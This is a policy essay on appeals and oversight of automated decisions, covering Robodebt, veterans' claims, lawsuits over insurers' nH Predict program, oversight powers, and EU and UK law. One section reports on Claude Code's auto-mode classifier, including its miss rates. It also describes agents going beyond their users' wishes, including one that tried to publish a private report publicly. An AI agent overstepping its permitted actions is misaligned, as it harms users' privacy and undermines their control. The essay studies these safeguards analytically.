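Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100 a fortnight. According to the averaged figures, he was overpaid by $250 each fortnight, or $3,250 over 13 fortnights. The scheme's 10% "recovery fee" brings the debt to $3,575, although he actually owes nothing.

The amounts are hypothetical, but Deanna Amato was in a similar position. According to Austaxpolicy, she had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then stopped to study. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and few recipients do. Among recipients with any earnings, income was stable across the tax year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit, and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments.

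Before Robodebt, officials compared tax and benefit records to choose files for a person to review. The reviewer often asked the recipient and the employer for more information, as Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Robodebt gave recipients an income figure and left them to disprove it. If they didn't reply, or the department rejected their explanation, they had a debt. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people would have needed payslips several years old.

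The government's lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The scheme went ahead without a change to the law, and the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about $751 million of this, partly by cutting people's benefits and taking their tax refunds.

### The tribunal that could replace the decision

Anyone who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal reconsidered the whole case and could replace the department's decision with its own, a power Hungarian law had denied the court in *Torubarov*.

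In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that a person owed anything. He had sent the department a list of legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department didn't attend. It replied in writing, but skipped two questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled against the method four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times.

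Carney was not the only tribunal member to doubt debts based on averaging. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents, later counted 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging. In about 114 others, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances. It therefore rejected averaging in 79% of these decisions, although it called the debts unlawful in only some of the 431. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that the members who accepted averaging had not considered the relevant legal provisions and principles, which Carney had considered.

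The department could have challenged these rulings in the tribunal's second tier, which usually publishes its decisions, but it never did. Its lawyers read the rulings and found no legal error that would justify a challenge. In May 2018, the advice against one challenge gave another reason, that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The department accepted each defeat, which let it keep using the method. Claimants who won had no reason to appeal, so the question did not go any higher. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish the results, so other people with debts couldn't find out about them. The department should have mentioned Carney's ruling in later cases but did not. It justified carrying on by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected averaging.

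The tribunal could cancel a debt, but it could not order the department to stop averaging. It ruled against the department about once for every thousand people the department pursued under the scheme. The department therefore lost little money from these rulings, because each one cancelled only a single debt.

The rulings weren't widely shared inside the government either. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) found that nobody told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about them, although the secretary had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. It recommended that both departments involved set up a system for identifying important tribunal decisions and showing them to senior officials.

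Carney had more influence after September 2017, when the government did not renew his appointment. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that the government was trying to prevent scrutiny. In 2018 Carney published an article attacking the scheme. The article and another tribunal ruling prompted the department in charge of social security policy to ask an outside law firm for advice. The firm's draft advice, in August 2018, concluded that the law did not allow averaging. The department never had the draft finalized and did not act on it.

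The method itself changed only after Amato brought a test case in the Federal Court in 2019. The government admitted that the scheme was unlawful, and in November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. The following year it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

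Kyrou, a judge, thinks the legislation for a replacement tribunal would have exposed the problem by March 2017. The legislation requires the new tribunal to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and to tell ministers about recurring errors. But he concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling from the tribunal's senior panel by offering the claimant a good settlement. American patients accuse a health insurer of something similar (see below).

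### When nobody is hiding the rulings

American veterans' disability claims, which people decide, suggest that corrections can fail to spread even when nobody is trying to hide them. So officials who understood the rulings and ignored them may not fully explain Robodebt.

A veteran who disagrees with a decision on a claim can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and from there to a specialist court. Both can remand a case, or send it back. Under the older of the Board's two appeal systems, a remanded claim that doesn't succeed returns to the Board, which may remand it again. Nearly 60% of the returned claims pending in 2022 had been remanded at least twice.

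This figure overstates how often a typical claim is sent back, because it leaves out claims that succeeded quickly and are no longer pending. An extra remand also doesn't always mean that somebody repeated an error. A medical examination can go out of date while the veteran waits, and the Board may then need another. Still, for the veterans in that 60%, an overseer had found something wrong at least twice without settling the claim.

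The Board also tried to catch errors before its decisions went out. It picked about one draft in 20 at random for a legal check, so researchers could compare checked and unchecked decisions as if in an experiment. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) found that the check made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned the result. They attribute this to the program's goal of reporting the Board's accuracy, since reviewers who flagged more errors made that figure worse.

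The court's corrections are often hard to learn from. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, criticize how the court reviews the Board's written reasons. When the court remands a case because the Board explained its decision poorly, it leaves open whether the veteran should get the benefit, so the remand gives little guidance on the next veteran with the same injury.

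### Seven denials in 30 days

Many people on Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, get their cover through private insurers' Medicare Advantage plans. These plans pay for post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients are suing two of the largest insurers, Humana and UnitedHealth, alleging that they use the output of a program called nH Predict to cut off this care too early. The program compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar patients. Neither case has gone to trial.

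According to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), the patients allege that Humana disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from the program's answer and refuses to show patients the program's reports. Patients can appeal to an independent reviewer, who can restore the benefits. But the patients allege that when one of them wins, Humana asks for updated medical records and issues another denial, and the patient has to start again.

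One patient, Sharon Merkley, says Humana denied her the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after a successful appeal. About a month later she was in hospital, and she says Humana issued five more denials, again after successful appeals. According to the complaint, Humana had no factual basis for any of the 12 denials.

If this is true, it shows a limit of substitution that the asylum and visa cases did not. A person is granted asylum once, but an insurer repeatedly decides whether a patient still needs care. A reviewer can replace today's denial, but the insurer will decide again next week, and may have good reason to, because patients recover. In *Torubarov*, Advocate General Bobek would not accept a trivial new fact as an excuse for restoring the old decision. The complaint alleges that Humana did not have even a trivial new fact.

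The complaint also says that when a patient reaches an administrative law judge, the third stage of appeal, Humana usually pays. When it pays, the judge never examines how Humana made the decision.

Humana says the claims are false, McKnight's reported. In its *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2024), Humana asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that patients must complete all four stages of Medicare's appeal process before they can sue, a requirement lawyers call exhaustion.

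In August 2025 the court ruled that patients could bring most of the claims against Humana without first exhausting administrative appeals, because those claims concerned how Humana makes decisions rather than whether it should have paid for a particular stay. To prove that Humana had promised an individual assessment but used a program instead, a patient would not have to show that the program's decision in her case was wrong.

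Where a claim did depend on the benefits decision, the court waived the requirement to finish the appeals, because patients who go without care may end up back in hospital, and a later payment can't undo that. The court also thought that making patients finish the appeals would be futile if each win led only to another denial.

The court has not decided whether Humana did what the patients allege. At this stage it had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true and ask whether they would support a case. It dismissed four of the eight claims, three of which the patients had already conceded. It allowed the claims for breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, unjust enrichment and fraud. The opinion contradicts itself on unjust enrichment, but the final order lets that claim proceed. The parties were planning the next steps by October 2025, when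 the court issued its *Scheduling Order* (2025).

### What a lawsuit about the process can reach

The UnitedHealth case in Minnesota has progressed further. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict for patients in skilled nursing facilities. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for its Optum business called it "a guide" to the help a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. By UnitedHealth's account, coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

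The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) left that dispute for later and decided which documents UnitedHealth must give the patients. These include documents on how the program works, what it was for, and whether its designers meant it to take over decisions from doctors. They also cover what UnitedHealth's internal AI review board wrote about the program, and how the company assessed and paid the staff who recommend care. UnitedHealth can withhold the program's source code, data and rules, because the judge did not think they were relevant to whether the company broke its promise.

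The judge did think a 2024 Senate investigation was relevant. According to the order, the investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to look closely at the program, but it doesn't show that the program caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong.

The case is still in its early stages. The patients hope to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until September 2026 to submit expert evidence in support of this. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense.

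Federal law limits the claims patients can bring in these lawsuits. Disputes about whether Medicare should cover someone's care belong in the appeal process, and federal standards override many state-law claims about coverage. In Minnesota, only the contract claims survived. They depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) gives the amount patients overpaid for their insurance as one measure of their loss.

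Patients can get their care restored on appeal, but an appeal can't change the program. The lawsuit can examine the program, though it won't decide whether any particular patient should have stayed in the nursing facility. Even if the lawsuit succeeds, UnitedHealth might not change how it makes decisions. If UnitedHealth broke a promise that doctors would make the decisions, it could keep the program and change the promise. The patients suing Humana have asked for more, including an order that medical professionals assess each claim.

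### How much appeals can correct

The patients suing Humana allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial and that 90% of the appeals succeed, according to JD Supra. If both figures are right and an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients would appeal about 200 and win about 180, so appeals would correct about 0.18% of all denials.

It doesn't follow that 90% of the other denials were wrong. People with strong cases, or with a doctor or relative to help them, are probably more likely to appeal. But appeals do little even if the other denials were much better:

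| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | All wrong denials | Share that appeals correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90,000 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10,160 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1,178 | 15% |

Granting every appeal that deserved to succeed could correct at most 20 more denials. Persuading ten times as many people to appeal could add as many as 1,620 corrections, though the success rate would probably fall as people with weaker cases appealed. Changing the insurer's process can do as much without anyone having to appeal. In the middle row, preventing one wrong denial in ten would spare about 1,000 patients.

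For the same reason, a high success rate on appeal is poor evidence of how often a system is wrong overall, though the reasons appeals succeed can be much better evidence. The people who took their Robodebt debts to the tribunal were not a random sample either, so the 79% failure rate doesn't apply to everybody else. But Carney's objection was that averaged income can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The program averaged everyone's income in the same way, so one well-reasoned ruling was enough to cast doubt on hundreds of thousands of debts.

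Sending a case back without reasons, or quietly paying the claim, loses the most here because the benefits office doesn't learn what caused the error. If the appeals official grants the woman's claim and records only that her appeal succeeded, the office can count one more error. But if the official also writes that the model treated a loan as income, the office can search its files for other claimants whose deposits came from relatives.

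### Why a correction stops at the case

In all three systems, the overseer decides individual cases but doesn't control what caused the errors. In Robodebt, the cause was a formula and the policy behind it. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, it was the habits and incentives of the people writing decisions. If the patients are right about nH Predict, it is a program and the instructions to follow it. The cause gets corrected only if someone notices what the cases have in common, has the authority to change the system, and wants to change it.

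In Robodebt, the department's lawyers had the rulings, but the will to act on them was missing. The Board set out to find its errors, but its way of measuring success discouraged reviewers from recording them. According to the patients, Humana saves money as long as few people appeal. A vendor or benefits office with no bad motives could still fail at the first step if it files each successful appeal under the claimant's name and never compares the appeals.

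Language models widen the gap between correcting a single case and correcting the system that decided it, because a deployed model doesn't learn from a lost appeal as an official might. With a model, someone has to be made responsible for even the small amount of learning that officials do on their own.

There is a fair argument for correcting only the case under appeal. An appeal shows the overseer one set of facts, often with only one side present, and the overseer may be wrong. If the department had rewritten its program after every tribunal decision, it would have dropped averaging after Carney's ruling and restored it after one of the 114 rulings that accepted it. A mistaken change to the program also harms everyone it decides about, rather than one person. These are good reasons to check a ruling before applying it widely, perhaps by asking a higher court, but they don't excuse the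 department, which avoided that check.

How far judicial review can close the gap is not well understood. UK researchers have studied its effects on public bodies for years, but Hall (2022), in *A Judge Over Your Mechanical Shoulder*, points out that they had neglected its effects on automated administration. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, gave a lecture on the ways judicial review is and is not yet suited to examining automated decisions.

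The cases here suggest that an automated system can change when somebody challenges its method and the government concedes. Amato's lawsuit changed the system within months, after hundreds of tribunal decisions had failed to do so. South Africa's grant applicants also challenged the whole process and won, although the state's appeal is still undecided. Both cases depended on people who were willing to challenge the system in court when they could have settled for a correction of their own case.

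Once the people in charge do decide to change a program, the change can spread much faster than it would among officials, because nobody has to persuade thousands of staff to read a judgment. But a new rule for future cases doesn't help people the old one has already harmed. Someone has to find them, work out what each lost, and pay them.

Compensating Robodebt's victims has taken longer than the scheme lasted. A first settlement paid out about $112 million. Some victims tried to reopen the case after the royal commission published documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, for which about 116,000 people had registered. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individually assessed losses should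 start in mid-2028. That is more than 11 years after Carney first ruled that averaging could not prove a debt.

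## Which further powers make correction work, and what they cost

The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals could replace any decision a claimant disputed, but the government kept averaging people's incomes. The official who reviews the woman's unemployment claim has even less power, because the official can only reject a wrong refusal. The tribunal and the official need different further powers. Each power deals with a particular kind of failure and requires the overseer to know more than that a decision is wrong.

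| Power | Failure it cures | Failure it leaves | What the overseer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry limit with escalation | Endless returns, and wrong answers that pass on a late attempt | Errors that the next decision-maker shares | The number of rejections, and who does better on such cases |
| Binding directions | An error that the overseer can name | Any other error in the decision | The fact or rule that the model got wrong |
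| Substitution | A model that can't reach the right answer | The same error in other people's cases | The right answer |
| Halting the system | Further wrong decisions | Cases that still need a decision | How common the errors are, and what happens while the system is off |
| Ordering a change | The cause of the errors | Past decisions, and any new errors the change brings | The cause, and how to test the repair |

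### A limit on retries

A retry limit requires the least knowledge, since the overseer only has to count attempts. The overseer of the 1,000 benefit claims, who accepts 95% of right decisions and rejects 90% of wrong ones, should stop after three attempts, because a fourth would add more wrong decisions than right ones. After three attempts, 191 claimants are still waiting, and 189 of their claims are hard. The limit helps these claimants only if their claims then go to another decision-maker that can correctly decide the cases the model gets wrong.

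Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a limit of this kind in its auto mode, where a second model, called the classifier, reviews riskier actions before they run. The classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage or sending sensitive data to outside addresses, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. It can't write a better command, but the agent receives a reason for the block, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule that applied. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software also instructs the agent to respect the block and find a safer way to do the job.

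After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for permission again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

These limits are unlikely to be reached by chance. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such mistakes were independent, the chance of it blocking three harmless actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million, and it would need to review about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks. A run of blocks therefore probably has a common cause. The agent may keep proposing something dangerous, or the classifier may lack a fact that would show the actions are safe.

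In its guide to configuring auto mode, Anthropic says that repeated blocks on the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. The remedy is to add the destination to a list of trusted places, which changes the overseer but not the agent.

The limit gives less protection against dangerous actions that the classifier lets through. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. If an agent proposed three such actions and the misses were independent, at least one would get past the classifier 43% of the time. The sample is small, and the current rate may be lower because Anthropic has since moved to a newer classifier model.

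Blocking works fairly well here because doing nothing is often acceptable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, which achieved the main aim of keeping the report private, and the software asked the user what to do next.

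An agent that runs overnight may have nobody to escalate to. Anthropic's software used to end such runs when they reached the limit, but under the current rules it skips the blocked action and the agent continues. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic (2026) added an option for unattended runs that automatically denies anything that would otherwise need a user's answer, and in November it added a similar setting for terminal sessions. The thresholds are still three and 20, but without a user to take over, the agent again faces an overseer that can only refuse.

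The person who takes over may also be worse than the classifier at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the command in one permission request with an obviously dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

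Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. The test also resembles ordinary permission requests more than escalation. A user who sees a prompt only after three blocks has a reason to pay attention. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they can be critical when a question seems important. An escalated case should therefore include its history of rejections, so that the person can see it isn't routine.

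### Directions that bind

A direction is useful to an overseer who knows part of the answer. The official may know that the brother's deposit was a loan but not whether the woman's savings are below the limit. With a direction, the official can require the model to treat the deposit as a loan and leave the rest to the model.

Suppose such directions raise the model's chance of getting a hard claim right from 5% to 60%. With the same overseer and unlimited retries, the share of those claims that end in a wrong decision would fall from 67% to about 7%. A mistaken direction can do as much harm as a correct one does good, because the model becomes more likely to give the wrong answer and the overseer is likely to accept an answer that follows the direction.

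An instruction binds a model only if something other than the model enforces it. In auto mode, a user can tell the agent not to publish any code before a review, and the classifier will block earlier attempts. But the classifier looks for that instruction in the conversation at every check, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software applies in every mode.

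The benefits office has the same choice. It can add a sentence to the model's context explaining that the deposit was a loan, and hope the model takes it into account. Or its software can remove the deposit from the income figures before the model sees them, so that the model can't count it as income from those figures even if it ignores the explanation. In effect, the official has substituted their own finding on one fact and left the rest of the decision to the model.

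That works for facts and simple rules. It's much harder to enforce a direction such as "give proper weight to her caring responsibilities", because no program can easily check whether the model has complied. The official would again have to read the new decision and judge it.

### When substitution pays

On the first attempt, the overseer of the 1,000 claims rejects about 352 decisions, of which 320 are wrong and 32 are right. About 95 of these claims are easy and 257 are hard. If the model keeps retrying until the overseer accepts a decision, the false-acceptance formula implies that about 1% of the easy claims and two thirds of the hard ones will end in a wrong decision, or 49% of the returned claims overall. Substitution therefore does better than unlimited retries if the overseer decides more than 51% of the returned claims correctly.

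That bar is harder to meet than it may sound, because most of the returned claims are hard. Suppose an official would get 95% of easy claims and 40% of hard ones right. The official would then be right on 78.5% of all 1,000 claims, well above the model's 64.5%, but on only 55% of the 352 returned claims. To find out whether its officials should replace the model's decisions, an office has to test them on the kind of claims that come back, because a random sample would overstate their accuracy on those claims.

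The overseer can also let the model try again before taking over. The next table shows how many of the 1,000 claims end in a right decision, depending on when the overseer takes over. It assumes the overseer is equally accurate on every returned claim. Unlimited retries would produce 792 right decisions.

| Returned claims the overseer gets right | Takes over after one rejection | After two | After three |
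|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 753 | 799 | 804 |
| 60% | 824 | 846 | 842 |
| 80% | 894 | 892 | 880 |
| 90% | 929 | 916 | 899 |

A second attempt resolves most of the easy returned claims, and 79% of the decisions that pass on that attempt are right. An overseer who is less accurate than that should allow a second attempt. Only half of the decisions that pass on the third attempt are right, so an overseer who gets 60% of returned claims right should take over after the second rejection. Even an overseer who gets only 40% right does slightly better by deciding after two or three rejections than by allowing unlimited retries.

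Waiting also leaves the overseer fewer claims to decide: 352 after one rejection, 233 after two and 191 after three. An office with few staff might accept slightly fewer right decisions in return, although each extra attempt also gives the overseer more decisions to check.

All this changes if there are only two possible answers. An overseer who can see that a refusal is wrong then knows that the right answer is to grant the claim. By reversing each rejected decision, the overseer would get 320 of the 352 returned claims right, or 91%. So when the office can only grant or refuse a claim, an overseer reliable enough to reject decisions is usually reliable enough to replace them.

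When a decision has many possible answers, spotting a fault is much easier than correcting it. An official may notice that the woman's award leaves out a housing supplement without being able to work out how the supplement interacts with her other income. The tests that check a coding agent's work are an extreme example, because they can detect a failure but can't write the fix. An overseer that can't correct the fault gains nothing from the power to substitute. It should give a direction if the fault is clear enough to name, and otherwise escalate.

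### How good are people's overrides?

The best-known evidence on overrides comes from bail hearings in an American city, where judges could see an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial and could depart from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random ones. Part of this result is an estimate, because nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

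If the benefits official rejected decisions at random, 64.5% of the rejected decisions would be right, and reversing them would do more harm than good. The 91% in the example depends on an overseer who can tell right decisions from wrong ones, which the bail judges mostly couldn't do.

But 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. This suggests giving the power to substitute decisions to people with a good record of using it, in cases where they have information the model lacks. An official who has telephoned the woman's brother about the loan meets the second condition, but reading the same file as the model and forming a different impression isn't enough.

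Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the system to begin with, but worse than the system alone when the system was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, which is what most overseers do.

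People also override too little. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% came from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. These clinicians could already disagree with the AI, so giving them more power would not have helped.

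None of these studies examined the choice the benefits official faces. They compared people's overrides with the system's original answers, but the official has already rejected the original answer and must either decide the case or send it back. Overriding can be worse than leaving a good system alone but better than ten more attempts by a system that gets this kind of case wrong. The bail study is therefore mainly a warning about careless rejection, because rejecting a good decision puts it at risk.

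### Stopping the system, or changing it

Replacing a wrong decision with a correct one still helps only one claimant at a time. If the model miscounts loans in hundreds of claims, someone needs the power to stop it.

An official deciding whether to halt the model needs to know how common its errors are, which is hard to judge from appeals alone. The official also needs to know what will happen while the model is off. Suppose the model handles 1,000 claims a week and the staff can handle 200. With unlimited retries, 208 of the 1,000 claimants would get a wrong decision. If the office stops the model, 800 people a week get no decision. That might be better if the office makes provisional payments in the meantime, but not if they have to wait with nothing.

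The benefits office can suspend the model for only some claims. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiology committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it gets wrong. The office could likewise take over all claims that include a deposit from a relative and leave the rest to the model, provided that officials have recorded why they rejected each decision.

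Changing the system is the only power that removes the cause of an error, and it requires the most knowledge. Someone has to work out why the model miscounts loans, choose a repair, and check that the repair doesn't break decisions that used to be right. The model that learned from correct counterexamples and then stopped recognizing true theorems shows why that check is needed.

An office that rents its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but can rewrite its instructions, change its input data or switch to another model. Gaube and colleagues point out that effective changes may require knowledge of how several companies built and maintain the system, including where the training data came from. Unless the contract obliges the vendor to make repairs, the office may have the formal power to order them but no way to enforce the order.

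### What the law grants

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stop it and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, stresses that overseers must actually be able to overturn the result, not just be present.

By Bauer's account, the European Commission took the same view in its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. Under the draft, some systems can escape the high-risk category, but a company can't take a system out of it by adding a person who is unable to overturn the output. This rule covers classification and doesn't define what Article 14 requires, and the final version may differ. But it counts against reading Article 14 as requiring only a reject button, at least if the system can make the rejected decision again.

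If the office can only grant or refuse a claim, reversing a refusal is substitution, because it grants the claim. Reversal doesn't supply a new figure when the amount is in dispute, so the overseer needs to be able to override the output with another one. The article covers both reversing and overriding, but it doesn't specify what must happen after someone disregards an output.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes decisions about benefits, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Bauer notes that until late 2027, contracts will largely determine whether an overseer has real powers.

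Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. When a contract or a person's consent allows a company to make such a decision, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a statute authorizes the decision, as is often the case for public benefits, the statute must provide its own suitable safeguards.

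Article 22(3) doesn't specify what the intervening human must be able to do. European data protection authorities have issued guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should consider any new information the affected person provides. On that reading, the article gives the reviewer the power of substitution, so an official who could only return the woman's claim to the same model would not satisfy it.

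Baum and Laux compare the two laws and argue that Article 14 may protect people better. As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a human took part in the decision, so having someone approve every output without reading it might be enough to avoid it. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to intervene effectively. The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this difference. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a company can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on a decision the score has already determined.

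The laws also give their powers to different people. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override a system, but gives the claimant no right to demand an override. Article 22(3) gives the claimant a right to human intervention, but leaves the reviewer's exact powers to guidance. A claimant who wants a correct decision needs both the right to human intervention and a reviewer who can override the system.

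In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that allow more automated decisions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. When such a decision is significant, the organization must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act doesn't expressly require that the human be able to replace the decision. An intervention seems inadequate if the human can only ask the same program again, but a court may have to settle the point.

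Article 14(4) of the AI Act gives overseers only one power over the system itself, which is to stop it. Neither Article 22(3) of the GDPR nor its British replacement gives the person reviewing a decision the power to order a change to the model. Regulators, however, can require companies to correct a system or withdraw it from the market if they are market surveillance authorities under the AI Act. Data protection authorities can order an organization to bring its processing into line with the law, or ban the processing.

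An order to comply usually lets the organization choose the repair, so it is also a kind of remittal, but of the whole system rather than a single decision. Like the appeals official, the regulator has to decide how specific to make its directions, whether it can recognize an adequate repair, and what to do if the second version has the same fault.

### Who should hold each power

The framework by Gaube and colleagues divides oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. It provides one way to distribute these powers among roles, and one person may fill more than one role.

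In the benefits office, the appeals official would belong to the real-time layer. This official sees the woman's file and can talk to her, so is best placed to give directions, escalate her claim or decide it. A team in the systemic layer would see every rejection and the reason for it. It could notice that deposits from relatives keep leading to rejections, take those claims away from the model and rewrite its instructions. A compliance officer or outside regulator could order the team to act if it didn't, and could check afterwards that the repair had worked.

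The layers can't replace one another. As Baum and Laux point out, only someone who intervenes before a decision takes effect can change that decision. People who review a month's records, or who set limits on the system in advance, shape how it will decide later cases. The office therefore needs a real-time overseer with the power to decide the woman's claim, even if an excellent team retrains the model every month.

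Auto mode divides its powers in a similar way. Anthropic lets a company's administrators set rules for the classifier that individual developers can't remove. Developers can add their own rules, which may include exceptions to the company's milder restrictions. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a separate ban that applies before the classifier checks the action and that no developer can override. Developers can correct most mistaken blocks, but they can't switch off the protections that matter most to the company.

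Overseers need more than authority to correct decisions. Gaube and colleagues' list of requirements also includes relevant skills, an accurate understanding of the situation and the willingness to act. Intervening must also be practical in the time available. An official who has the legal power to decide claims but a target of 60 reviews a day will probably decide very few themselves.

### The case against one powerful overseer

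There are good reasons not to give all these powers to one person or office, though doing so would be simpler. Nobody would have to pass reports between layers, and a person who understood the problem with loans could fix both the woman's claim and the model the same afternoon.

Overseers can lose the skill to substitute their own decisions through lack of practice, even if they keep the power to do so. Gaube and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who examine the bowel for growths. After AI assistance came into use, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. But an overseer whose accuracy on returned claims fell from 60% to 50% would drop below the 51% threshold even if their formal powers stayed the same.

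Sending all the difficult cases to a single office makes this worse, because only the people there still learn to decide them. An office could reduce the risk by having many officials decide a sample of claims from scratch, without seeing the model's answer. That would keep them in practice and show how often they get such claims right, which the office needs to know before it lets them replace the model's decisions.

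An official who can override any decision is also easy to blame for every bad one, including those caused by a faulty design. Gaube and colleagues warn that organizations can use overseers as scapegoats in this way. Dividing the powers can blur responsibility too. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave a problem to the other. The remedy in both cases is to write down who must act, and on what evidence. For example, if the systemic team must respond to any fault that officials report five times, the team is responsible if it doesn't.

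The most serious objection is that nobody checks the overseer. Baum and Laux argue that a person who has to act for a process to work becomes part of it, and may lose the critical distance that oversight requires. An official who has decided a claim is badly placed to notice that the decision is wrong. Baum and Laux recommend an independent reviewer in another layer, or a system that shows the official where their judgment departs from an outside standard.

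Sending a case back provides a little of this checking without extra work. The overseer of the 1,000 claims rejects 352 decisions at first, and 32 of those were right. Nearly all of the 32 are on easy claims, so if they go back to the model, it will probably give the right answer again and the overseer will probably accept it the second time. Only about one in 86 of the easy ones would end in a wrong decision. This depends on the overseer judging afresh each time, because one who has misunderstood the rule will reject the right answer again. But an overseer who immediately reverses the rejected decisions gets all 32 wrong, and those claimants then need someone else to appeal to.
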